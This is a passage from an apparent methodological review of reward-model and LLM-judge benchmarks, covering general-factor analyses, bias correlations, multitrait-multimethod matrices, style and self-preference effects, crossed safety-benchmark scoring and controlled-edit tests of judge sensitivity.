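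Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The general factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Converting the scores to a stretched scale made the general factor more dominant on the leaderboard Zhu analyzed, the opposite of what happened in Kearns's data.

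Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct, and the results conflicted. In the structural test, Zhu counted a factor only if it explained more than expected from random data. Only the general factor passed, so this test found no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors explained 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for a simple average. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

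The two tests differ in how large a second factor must be. With only 96 configurations, it has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, but even a small one can improve predictions. Predictions also improved for the eight other benchmarks, which shows that the whole set has more than one dimension, but not that economic skill is one of them. The improvement depended on the prediction method. Linear methods, which were the most accurate, predicted better with three factors, but methods based on decision trees predicted better with the average.

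Larger and newer models may score higher because they are more able, so adjusting for size or date may remove some of the ability that a developer wants to measure. The adjusted correlations measure only how well two benchmarks agree about models of the same size or age.

### Removing the general factor from reward model scores

There seems to be no published analysis that removes a general factor from reward model benchmarks, but a calculation gives an idea of what it could do. If r is the correlation between two benchmarks, and g₁ and g₂ are their correlations with general ability, the correlation that remains is

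(r − g₁g₂) ÷ √((1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²)).

Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, JudgeBench correlates at 0.89 with RewardBench and at 0.50 with MT-Bench. If general ability correlated at 0.9 with JudgeBench and RewardBench and at 0.55 with MT-Bench, controlling for it would leave a correlation of only 0.01 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench. The correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench would still be 0.42, so those two would share something beyond general ability. These results depend on the assumed correlations, so researchers would need to measure the judges' general ability separately.

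The effect would probably be smaller among the eight older reward models, whose rankings may depend more on their training data. Adjusting for size or date would not remove that influence.

Desai and colleagues suggest removing the general factor by subtracting the first principal component, which is the weighted average that captures the most variation across the benchmarks. With a small set of benchmarks, the subtraction can itself create a false trade-off between skills. If seven benchmarks measured a single skill equally well and had no other trait in common, subtracting their average would leave a correlation of about −1/6 between every pair, as if skill on one benchmark came at the expense of skill on another. Using an outside measure instead, such as how well the base model answers ordinary test questions, would avoid this problem.

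### Social bias and RewardBench rank

Direct evidence on reward models is more limited. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned tests of safety, moral judgement and social bias into pairs of answers and compared the results with RewardBench scores for 24 models. Thirteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains them on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Researchers can use a DPO chatbot to score an answer by how much more likely the training made it.

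For stereotypes, each item pairs a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. The table gives rank correlations with RewardBench.

| Test | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Safety accuracy alone | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
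| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Across all 24 models, RewardBench seems to track accuracy but not the overall avoidance of stereotypes, which suggests that it measures social judgement and not bias. Among the 13 models left after excluding the DPO models, the correlation with accuracy falls to 0.48 and the correlation with avoiding stereotypes rises to 0.74, which suggests almost the opposite. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.1 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9), so it is uncertain even which of these two correlations is larger.

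Gender is the most consistent exception, since its correlation with RewardBench is weak or negative in both columns. The results for race and religion may reflect which base models the developers used, because their correlations across all 24 models disappear when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare models only within the same base family.

"Bias" also combines results that partly cancel out. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has an overall stereotype score close to neutral, but it favours stereotypes about gender and occupation and avoids those about race and religion. Averaging the four would hide the differences that a test of discriminant validity is supposed to detect.

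Even two tests of gender bias can disagree. Winogender compares sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician's customer. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B shows almost no preference on it, choosing the female version in about 51% of pairs. But on a second test, which pairs a sentence containing a gender stereotype with one that contradicts it, ArmoRM picks the stereotype about two-thirds of the time. Across 16 dedicated reward models, the strength of bias on the two tests has a rank correlation of 0.38, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. Both tests could be accurate, because Winogender tests for a general preference for male or female wording and the second tests for a preference for stereotypes.

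A reward model may also score well on avoiding stereotypes because it often fails to prefer relevant sentences to irrelevant ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward avoided stereotypes best among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. But when it had to choose between a stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, it chose the irrelevant one in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four models. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text made InternLM2 behave much more like the others, so its apparent lack of bias depended partly on the prompt.

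### Separate preferences inside a reward model

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for separate traits inside reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, uses the list of numbers that a reward model computes for a question and answer just before it produces a score. For each of six qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), they kept the reward model fixed and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from those numbers.

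A successful probe shows that a reward model represents a quality, but not that it uses that quality in its score. For example, a reward model could represent an answer's length without preferring long answers. MRMBench therefore measures something different from RewardBench, which tests only the final choice between answers.

Wang and colleagues report that no reward model ranks high on all six qualities, but the published scores are weak evidence that the qualities are separate traits. On the easier version of the benchmark, five quite different reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. This would happen if their probes had learned to do little more than give the most common label every time. Some of the helpfulness results may have the same problem.

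On the easier version, the rank correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness is about 0.0 across ten reward models in the main results table. This excludes UltraRM-13B, whose scores seem to be shifted by one column. Removing RM-Gemma-2B, which has the lowest harmlessness score and the highest helpfulness score, raises the correlation to 0.4, so the result depends too much on one model to support a conclusion about separate traits.

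Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with ten reward models and found that each probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the chatbot's performance on the same quality. They don't compare these with correlations between different qualities, such as harmlessness accuracy and verbosity performance. The ten reward models were trained from two base models on different amounts of data, so all six qualities may have improved together as the data increased.

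### Judges that merge their criteria

A judge that rates several qualities separately may not distinguish them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark with 500 difficult questions from real users. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In the study, four judges rated the comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

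Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was more distinct, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts. Asking for each rating separately changed the numbers considerably but kept the chatbots in much the same order, so having the judges give all the ratings in one reply does not fully explain the high correlations.

The five ratings also poorly predicted the verdict they were supposed to justify. Even when Feuer and colleagues allowed for different weights and for interactions between criteria, the ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning step. Some of this may be random variation, but the judges may also have used criteria they weren't asked to use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of LLM judges, cites other research in which judges often followed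 their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

Arena-Hard Auto normally converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. After the conversion, the five criteria explained almost 100% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency and makes the ranking look more certain than it is.

High correlations between criteria could mean that a judge confuses them, but they could also arise because a better chatbot may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better in style. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a correct answer in clumsy prose and a polished one with a mistake. If the judge rated the polished answer as more correct, it would be confusing the criteria.

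### Are preference and correctness one trait or two?

One reason to think the benchmarks measure two traits is that people can vote for a wrong answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a method using only the surface form of answers can reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, with the highest figure for MT-Bench's human votes. Random guessing would reproduce about half. A judge could therefore match a fair number of the votes without checking whether the answers were true.

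Some of the rankings also suggest that the benchmarks measure different qualities. Among the 21 judges, the two benchmarks with mostly objective labels, JudgeBench and RewardBench, agree more closely with each other than either does with MT-Bench. The reward models in Land and Bikel's audit were relatively strong on preference benchmarks and weak on multiple-choice mathematics, although the multiple-choice format may have disadvantaged them.

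However, a capable model can usually recognise both what is correct and what people will like. Across the 17 varied reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on PPE Preference and PPE Correctness had a correlation of 0.93.

The correlation between the same two tests is only 0.46 among the 24 older reward models. For this to be evidence that they measure different traits, two tests of correctness would have to correlate more strongly with each other. PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, which both have mostly objective labels, have a correlation of 0.60 among these models. But the 95% intervals are about 0.1 to 0.7 for the first pair and 0.3 to 0.8 for the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

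The eight-model matrix doesn't settle the question either. If PPE Preference and RMB count as tests of preference, and PPE Correctness and JudgeBench as tests of correctness, the HTMT is about 0.75. This is below the 0.85 limit for treating the two qualities as distinct, but JudgeBench still agrees better with PPE Preference than with PPE Correctness.

A bifactor account fits this mixed evidence best because it allows for high agreement across a wide range of models and lower agreement among similar ones. It is still a hypothesis for reward models, since nobody seems to have tested it on enough of them. It would also be hard to test with existing benchmarks, because preference and correctness benchmarks mostly also differ in where their labels and responses come from. An apparent correctness factor could therefore reflect how the benchmarks were built instead of correctness itself.

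## How much of a score comes from the method of testing

Researchers need to test the same trait with several methods, and several traits with the same method, to separate what preference and correctness benchmarks measure from the effects of how they were built.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed this design and a table for reading the results in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they wanted to give researchers a practical procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network lacked. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, so researchers can't tell from a single test how much each contributes to its scores.

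The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlations among tests of every combination of trait and method. Suppose researchers test a set of reward models for correctness and safety, and label the items for each trait both by human votes and by a check. The correctness check compares an answer with a known solution, and the safety check looks at whether a response refuses a request known to be harmful. This makes four tests and four kinds of cell in the matrix. The values below are invented.

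| What two tests share | Example | Correlation if traits dominate | Correlation if methods dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Correctness by votes, on two samples of items | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trait only | Correctness by votes and correctness by checks | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Method only | Correctness by votes and safety by votes | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Neither | Correctness by votes and safety by checks | 0.16 | 0.04 |

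The top row is reliability. Campbell and Fiske's criteria concern the other three rows. Tests that share only a trait should have a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This correlation should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. It should also be higher than those between tests that share only a method, which is harder to achieve. The traits should also relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. For example, if correctness correlates more with helpfulness than with safety when people vote, it should also do so when a program checks. This last criterion needs at least three traits.

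If traits dominate, the example passes, because 0.64 is higher than both 0.32 and 0.16. If methods dominate, two tests of correctness correlate at only 0.16, while correctness and safety correlate at 0.68 because both were measured by people's votes. A researcher who had only the votes might conclude that correctness and safety reflect a single skill. The researcher could not detect this mistake from the reliability of 0.80, which is the same in both cases.

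### Pairs or lists

RMB comes close to a small matrix of this kind. It tests two traits, helpfulness and harmlessness, in two formats, pairs and best-of-N lists, and Zhou and colleagues ran 19 reward models and judges on all four combinations. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.93 for helpfulness but only 0.65 for harmlessness. Harmlessness narrowly fails the criterion about shared methods, because its scores on pairs correlate more with helpfulness scores on pairs (0.69) than with harmlessness scores on lists (0.65).

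The suspicious rows for Skywork's two critic models cause the failure. Each critic has the same harmlessness score on pairs and lists, 0.614 for one and 0.578 for the other. Every other model scores 12 to 39 points lower on lists, because a list is harder to get right. Zhou and colleagues take the identical scores as a sign that critics are good at choosing from a list, but a copying error seems more likely. The matrix below leaves out both critics.

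| | Harmlessness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness, lists | | | 0.56 |

The correlations for the same trait in different formats are now 0.98 and 0.91, well above all the others. The format hardly affects the order of the models. This is a weak test of method effects, though, because both formats use the same requests, the same 14 response writers and the same GPT-4 grades.

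The matrix also shows positive correlations between helpfulness and harmlessness across all the models, which casts doubt on another of Zhou and colleagues' findings. They report a correlation of −0.57 between ranks on the two traits among the ten best models, and infer that reward models trade one off against the other. But they chose the ten by overall score, and a model weak on one trait can only reach the top ten by being strong on the other. That selection produces a negative correlation even where the two traits are unrelated.

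### Length and formatting

Style has a much larger effect. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In its normal comparisons the styles match, and in its hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

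The three groups use the same questions and planted errors, so they should rank reward models similarly if skill at finding errors determines the scores. Liu and colleagues published results for 36 models from 2024. The rank correlations calculated from these results are 0.45 between easy and normal comparisons, 0.30 between normal and hard, and −0.62 between easy and hard. Models that score higher when style favors the right answer therefore tend to score lower when it favors the wrong one.

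RM-Bench also divides its items by subject, which makes another matrix possible. Its traits are recognising factual errors in chat and recognising errors in mathematics, and its methods are the easy and hard comparisons.

| | Mathematics, easy | Chat, hard | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, easy | 0.55 | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Mathematics, easy | | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Chat, hard | | | 0.44 |

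This is an extreme form of the pattern in the example where methods dominate. The two chat tests correlate at −0.42 and the two mathematics tests at −0.77, while tests that share only a style condition correlate at 0.55 and 0.44. Land and Bikel found that wrong labels are common in the hard chat comparisons, but wrong labels can't explain the mathematics result, because Liu and colleagues checked those responses against known answers.

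One reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, illustrates how style affects these numbers. In mathematics, it scores 88% on easy comparisons, where the correct response is more elaborate, and 14% on hard ones, where the incorrect response is. On normal comparisons, where the styles match, it scores 51%, which is no better than guessing. When the styles differ, it usually picks the more elaborate response, whether or not that response is correct.

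RM-Bench's published average hides much of this, because high scores on easy comparisons offset low scores on hard ones. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B average 64.9 and 64.8. BTRM scores 90.7 on easy comparisons and 34.5 on hard ones, while SOLAR scores 57.5 and 69.4. Averaging over balanced conditions is a sensible way to keep style out of a ranking, but these two models would probably have very different effects in training.

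The matrix has limits as evidence. Liu and colleagues designed the comparisons so that style favors the correct answer in the easy ones and the wrong answer in the hard ones. Style probably matters less in benchmarks where it varies at random. Thirteen of the 36 models also come from the same Tulu family. The effect has also shrunk, at least among the best models. The leading Skywork model now averages 96.0, so it must score at least 88 on the hard comparisons even if it is perfect on the others.

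Reward models can have other preferences with similar effects, and RM-Bench doesn't control for them. Liu and colleagues found one reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation. Rating each quality separately doesn't necessarily help. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings clearly distinguished right responses from wrong ones only on the safety items. On mathematics and code items, its correctness ratings for right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

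### Who wrote the responses

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it might favour text that resembles its own. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts and answers from eight chatbots. They had many reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt and compared the average ranks by base model. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tulu. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain this. The preference was slight, but it remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same data.

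This preference can affect a benchmark score when different models wrote the right and wrong responses. If Llama had written most of the right responses, reward models built on Llama would have an advantage. If one model wrote both responses in a pair, as in JudgeBench, the preference should largely cancel out. The reversal between GPT-4o and Claude on the two sets of JudgeBench pairs therefore probably has another cause, such as how hard the questions were for the model that wrote the pairs.

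For most items in RM-Bench, the same model wrote both responses. For harmful requests, however, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama without safety training wrote the harmful replies. A reward model could get these 284 items right by recognising the writer, although the harmful content is probably easier to recognise than the writer.

Some choices about the responses matter little. Malik and colleagues built several versions of the factuality section of RewardBench 2 before choosing one. The wrong answers came from models' natural mistakes, from models told to insert subtle errors, or from both, and the answers within an item came from either one writer or several. Natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models to detect, but scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85, so the choice would not have changed the ranking much. For the section on precise instructions,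 Malik and colleagues required one writer per item. Otherwise a good answer that broke the instruction might be compared with a poor answer that followed it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

### Preference comes with votes, correctness with answer keys

The label source is the hardest of these methods to study because it varies little within a trait. The table classifies the main benchmarks.

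| Trait | Human votes | Grades from an LLM | Answer key, program or how the pair was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or helpfulness | MT-Bench, PPE Preference | RMB | RewardBench (chat) |
| Correctness | none | RewardBench 2 (factuality) | PPE Correctness, JudgeBench, RM-Bench (mathematics and code) |
| Safety | none | RMB | RewardBench, RM-Bench |

Every benchmark in the votes column tests preference, and nearly every test of correctness uses an answer key or a program. A preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark therefore usually differ in both trait and method. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, correlations between such tests are the least informative about either trait or method.

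PPE Preference and PPE Correctness have a correlation of 0.46 among the 24 older reward models. One explanation is that the label source has no effect, and that preference and correctness are separate traits with a correlation of 0.46. Another is that there is only one trait, which accounts for 46% of the variation in each score, while the method accounts for the other 54%. Leaving noise aside, both explanations predict a correlation of exactly 0.46. Testing more models would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Adding another preference benchmark based on votes would not help either, because it would share both trait and label source with the first. No analysis of these public scores alone can separate the two explanations.

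New labels could show how much of a score comes from the method of testing. Researchers could show people the pairs from a correctness benchmark and ask which answer is correct, which would fill one of the empty cells. They could also ask the same people which answer they prefer, so that the correctness and preference labels would come from the same people and cover the same responses.

Preference can't be crossed with testing methods as neatly. If preference means what people choose, votes define it instead of being one of several ways to measure it, so it can't have an answer key. Researchers can vary who votes, whose questions the voters see, and whether they compare two answers or rate one at a time. MT-Bench and PPE Preference differ in who votes and whose questions the voters see, but they also differ in the questions and responses themselves, so researchers can't separate the effects.

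### A crossed study of harm benchmarks

The best template for such a study is *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which examines five benchmarks that measure how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests. All five base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies, but each has its own prompts and its own scorer, which consists of a judge, the judge's instructions, and a rule for what counts as unsafe.

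Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers, which gave 25 conditions. They tested 13 open models, including three altered to stop them refusing requests and six trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answer. The tested models are chatbots, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. The results are more direct evidence about judges, because they show how much a measurement depends on which judge makes it.

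The five scorers gave very different results. For prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as harmful, while the strictest alternative, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effects of the prompts and the scorer by changing one while holding the other fixed. Changing the scorer gave a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the share of unsafe responses, compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05 in a one-sided test). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

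These figures measure how much the unsafe rates vary, but they don't show whether the models' ranking changes. A scorer that added 20 points to every model's rate would increase the standard deviation and leave the ranking intact. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also compared ranks, excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. The ranks of the models in between varied much more. One model trained for finance spanned nine places out of 13, depending on the prompts and scorer.

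They then applied Campbell and Fiske's criterion to ten categories of harm, treating them as traits and the benchmarks as methods. The table's middle column is the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm. The right-hand column is the average correlation between that harm and the others within one benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
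|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories meet the criterion, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.94, so these narrow passes are hard to distinguish from the narrow failures. Seven categories are better described as close to a tie, and three as clear failures.

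Privacy may be among the failures because scorers apply different standards for what is unsafe. The prompts they disagree on most include questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. One scorer counts any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another counts a response as unsafe only if it gives step-by-step instructions. The categories may also differ in content, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched them by name, and two benchmarks can put different prompts under "privacy". In that case, the low correlation comes partly from differences in the traits measured.

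The study also can't show which part of a scorer causes the disagreement, because each scorer combines a judge model, a set of instructions, a scale and a threshold. Desai and colleagues likewise found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between general chatbot benchmarks better than a shared concept did, though their benchmarks did not cross concepts with formats.

### Splitting a score into parts

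A crossed design also lets researchers estimate how much each source contributes. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) models an observed result as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. The paper points out that anyone who gives each model a single leaderboard score implicitly assumes that the method part is about zero. Its framework covers only open-ended text and excludes arithmetic and code, where changing one character can make a right answer wrong.

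For a set of reward models, a fuller version is

score = average for that test + model + (model × trait) + (model × method) + remainder.

The test's average reflects its difficulty, which affects every model equally and so doesn't change the ranking. The model term is how good a reward model is across all the tests. The interaction terms are how much better or worse than that it does on one trait, such as safety, and under one method, such as human votes. The remainder contains random error and anything specific to one combination of trait and method. Separating these two requires repeating the test with new items.

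The four kinds of cell in the matrix give these shares if the terms are unrelated and every test has the same spread of scores. Tests that share neither trait nor method have only the model term in common. In the invented example where traits dominate, their correlation is 0.16, so the model term accounts for 16% of the variation. Sharing only a trait raises the correlation from 0.16 to 0.64, so the model × trait term accounts for 48%. Sharing only a method raises it from 0.16 to 0.32, so the model × method term accounts for 16%. The remaining 20% is error. In the example where methods dominate, the shares are 4% for model, 12% for model × trait, 64% for model × method, and 20% for error.

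The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for RMB without the two critics. About 60% of the variation in ranks comes from the model, 34% from the model's interaction with the trait, and less than 1% from its interaction with the format. About 5% is left over.

When benchmarks differ in both trait and method, their scores can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study of safety benchmarks by David Gringras in which the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for most of the variance. This shows that different models did relatively well on different benchmarks, but each benchmark tests one trait with one method, so the interaction could come from either.

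Even a crossed design can give impossible estimates. In the RM-Bench matrix, tests that share neither subject nor style condition have an average correlation of −0.41. The model would then account for −41% of the variation, but a share cannot be negative. The calculation fails because it assumes the methods have unrelated effects, when here the effects are opposite.

Psychologists often use a more flexible model, in which each test has its own loading on a trait factor and on a method factor, and the factors may be correlated. With two traits and two methods, this model has ten unknowns (eight loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods) but only six correlations to estimate them from, so many solutions would fit equally well. Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle, but the estimation often fails to settle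 on a solution or produces negative variances. Psychologists still disagree about which version of the model to use. They usually have hundreds of test-takers, whereas a study of reward models might have a few dozen models, many of them built on the same base model.

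## Testing judges with controlled edits

Correlations show that scores rise and fall together, but not why. A reward model might do well on two mathematics benchmarks because it recognises correct mathematics, or because the correct answers in both happen to be tidier. On the causal account of validity, the benchmarks measure mathematical judgement only in the first case. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers change only the quality being tested and check whether the model's verdict changes, then change only the answer's presentation and check whether the verdict stays the same.

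*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing existing answers is a poor substitute for controlled edits. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negative reviews. Collecting more reviews of the same kind won't separate the two effects.

### One claim in four versions

Suppose that in a trial of 60 office workers, those who walked after lunch made slightly fewer typing errors that afternoon. A judge has to decide whether a claim goes beyond this evidence.

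| Version | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Walking after lunch may reduce typing errors among office workers. | Supported |
| Reworded | Among office workers, walking after lunch may reduce typing errors. | Supported |
| Covers more | Walking after lunch may reduce typing errors among all workers. | Overstated |
| Commits harder | Walking after lunch reduces typing errors among office workers. | Overstated |

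A judge that calls all four claims supported is right about the rewording but misses both overstatements. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Jianlin Chen and colleagues measure these two abilities separately:

invariance = share of surface edits after which the judge keeps its verdict

construct sensitivity = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge changes its own

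Whether an edit is a surface edit depends on what the judge is assessing. More formal wording doesn't change a claim's accuracy, but it matters to a judge of tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is a surface edit, since deleting "may" can change the correct verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

Neither invariance nor sensitivity implies the other. A judge that always answers "supported" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both are useless, but the first would pass any test of consistency. Similarly, some judges are highly repeatable but have a strong position bias.

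Averaging the two values hides this difference, because both judges get 0.5. The smaller of the two values is 0 for both useless judges and 1 for a perfect one, so Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But the smaller value doesn't show which fault a judge has. It could be 0.3 for a judge that misses most overstatements or for one that changes its verdict after most harmless rewordings.

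### What seven judges noticed

Chen and colleagues had one language model edit scientific sentences and a model from another family check that the facts hadn't changed. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided for each of 478 pairs whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The final test used the 342 pairs for which the majority confirmed the intended effect.

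People had to make this decision because a model would have kept only the overstatements it could already detect. An earlier version of the test kept an edit only if a model judged that the claim had become broader. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer. It described each change but labeled it unimportant.

Seven judges graded the sentences. A judge that changes its verdict readily will catch more overstatements, so Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or more. On average, the judges kept their verdict after nearly all surface edits (invariance 0.945), but also after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it (sensitivity 0.319).

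| Kind of edit | Change | Pairs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers more | Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 31 | 44.5% |
| Covers more | Extension to a neighbouring field | 25 | 44.5% |
| Covers more | One observation becomes a general rule | 26 | 35.8% |
| Covers more | Wider population | 34 | 29.9% |
| Commits harder | Condition removed | 33 | 37.9% |
| Commits harder | Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 49 | 23.5% |
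| Commits harder | Hedge removed, such as "may" | 48 | 21.0% |
| Surface only | Clauses reordered | 22 | 8.4% |
| Surface only | More formal wording | 54 | 5.3% |
| Surface only | Formatting added or removed | 20 | 2.9% |

The judges' sensitivity varied widely, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this difference may come from the cut-offs. A stricter cut-off lowers sensitivity, and Llama's higher invariance (0.979, compared with 0.917 for Claude) suggests that its cut-off was stricter. Claude gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. But its verdict changed after only 8% of surface edits, so random changes in its grades can't explain most of its sensitivity.

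On average, the judges caught 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that stated it more firmly, a gap of 12.1 points. All seven judges caught more of the broadening edits, though Llama's gap was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points and had decided in advance to count anything below 10 as a refutation. The observed gap is just above that threshold, and its interval runs from about 5 to 19 points.

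The dividing line is also uncertain. Judges noticed a missing condition more often than they noticed two of the four edits that broadened a claim. When Chen and colleagues regrouped the seven edits after seeing the data, the new grouping explained 50% of the variation between edits, up from 40%. A safer conclusion is that judges miss some kinds of overstatement much more than others, and that they overlook a missing "may" most often.

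These results cover only one construct, overstatement in scientific sentences, and none of the main reward model benchmarks focuses on it. Chen and colleagues say the study covers four domains but don't give separate results for them. Most of the judges are small or inexpensive models, although stronger ones were available in 2026. They also say in the summary that asking a chatbot to be accurate has opposite effects on how broad its claims are and how firmly it states them, but they have not run the experiment that would test this.

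*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested both sensitivity and invariance in five judges of text. It used 1,884 answers with planted faults, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas, and 516 harmless variants. People checked every planted fault. The study predates the work of Chen and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the two together in judges of text.

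Their results show that a judge can become more consistent on harmless variants while getting worse at detecting faulty answers. When GPT-4-Turbo graded one answer at a time and explained its grade, it kept its score for 71% of the harmless variants and changed it for about 52% of the faulty answers. With a detailed marking guide, it kept its score for 96% of the harmless variants but changed it for only 33% of the faulty answers. A developer who tested only consistency would have concluded that the guide was a clear improvement. The guide's three-point scale may partly explain the problem, since a five-point scale helped slightly.

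### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues suspected that benchmarks often fail to reveal how much judges miss, because a judge can get many items right from surface features alone. They trained three simple programs to predict which answer in a pair was preferred. One used only length, another used counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and the third used sequences of three to five characters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

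| Benchmark | Pairs | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The reported range of 55% to 67% covers four of the five datasets because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of pairs. RM-Bench's low figure fits its design, in which the right and wrong responses come in the same three styles.

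The percentages are not error rates. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the MT-Bench result arises because people prefer longer answers or because better answers tend to be longer. Their programs also learned each benchmark's quirks from its own labels, which a reward model trained on other data could not do. A sequence of five characters can contain a whole word, so the third program had access to some of the content.

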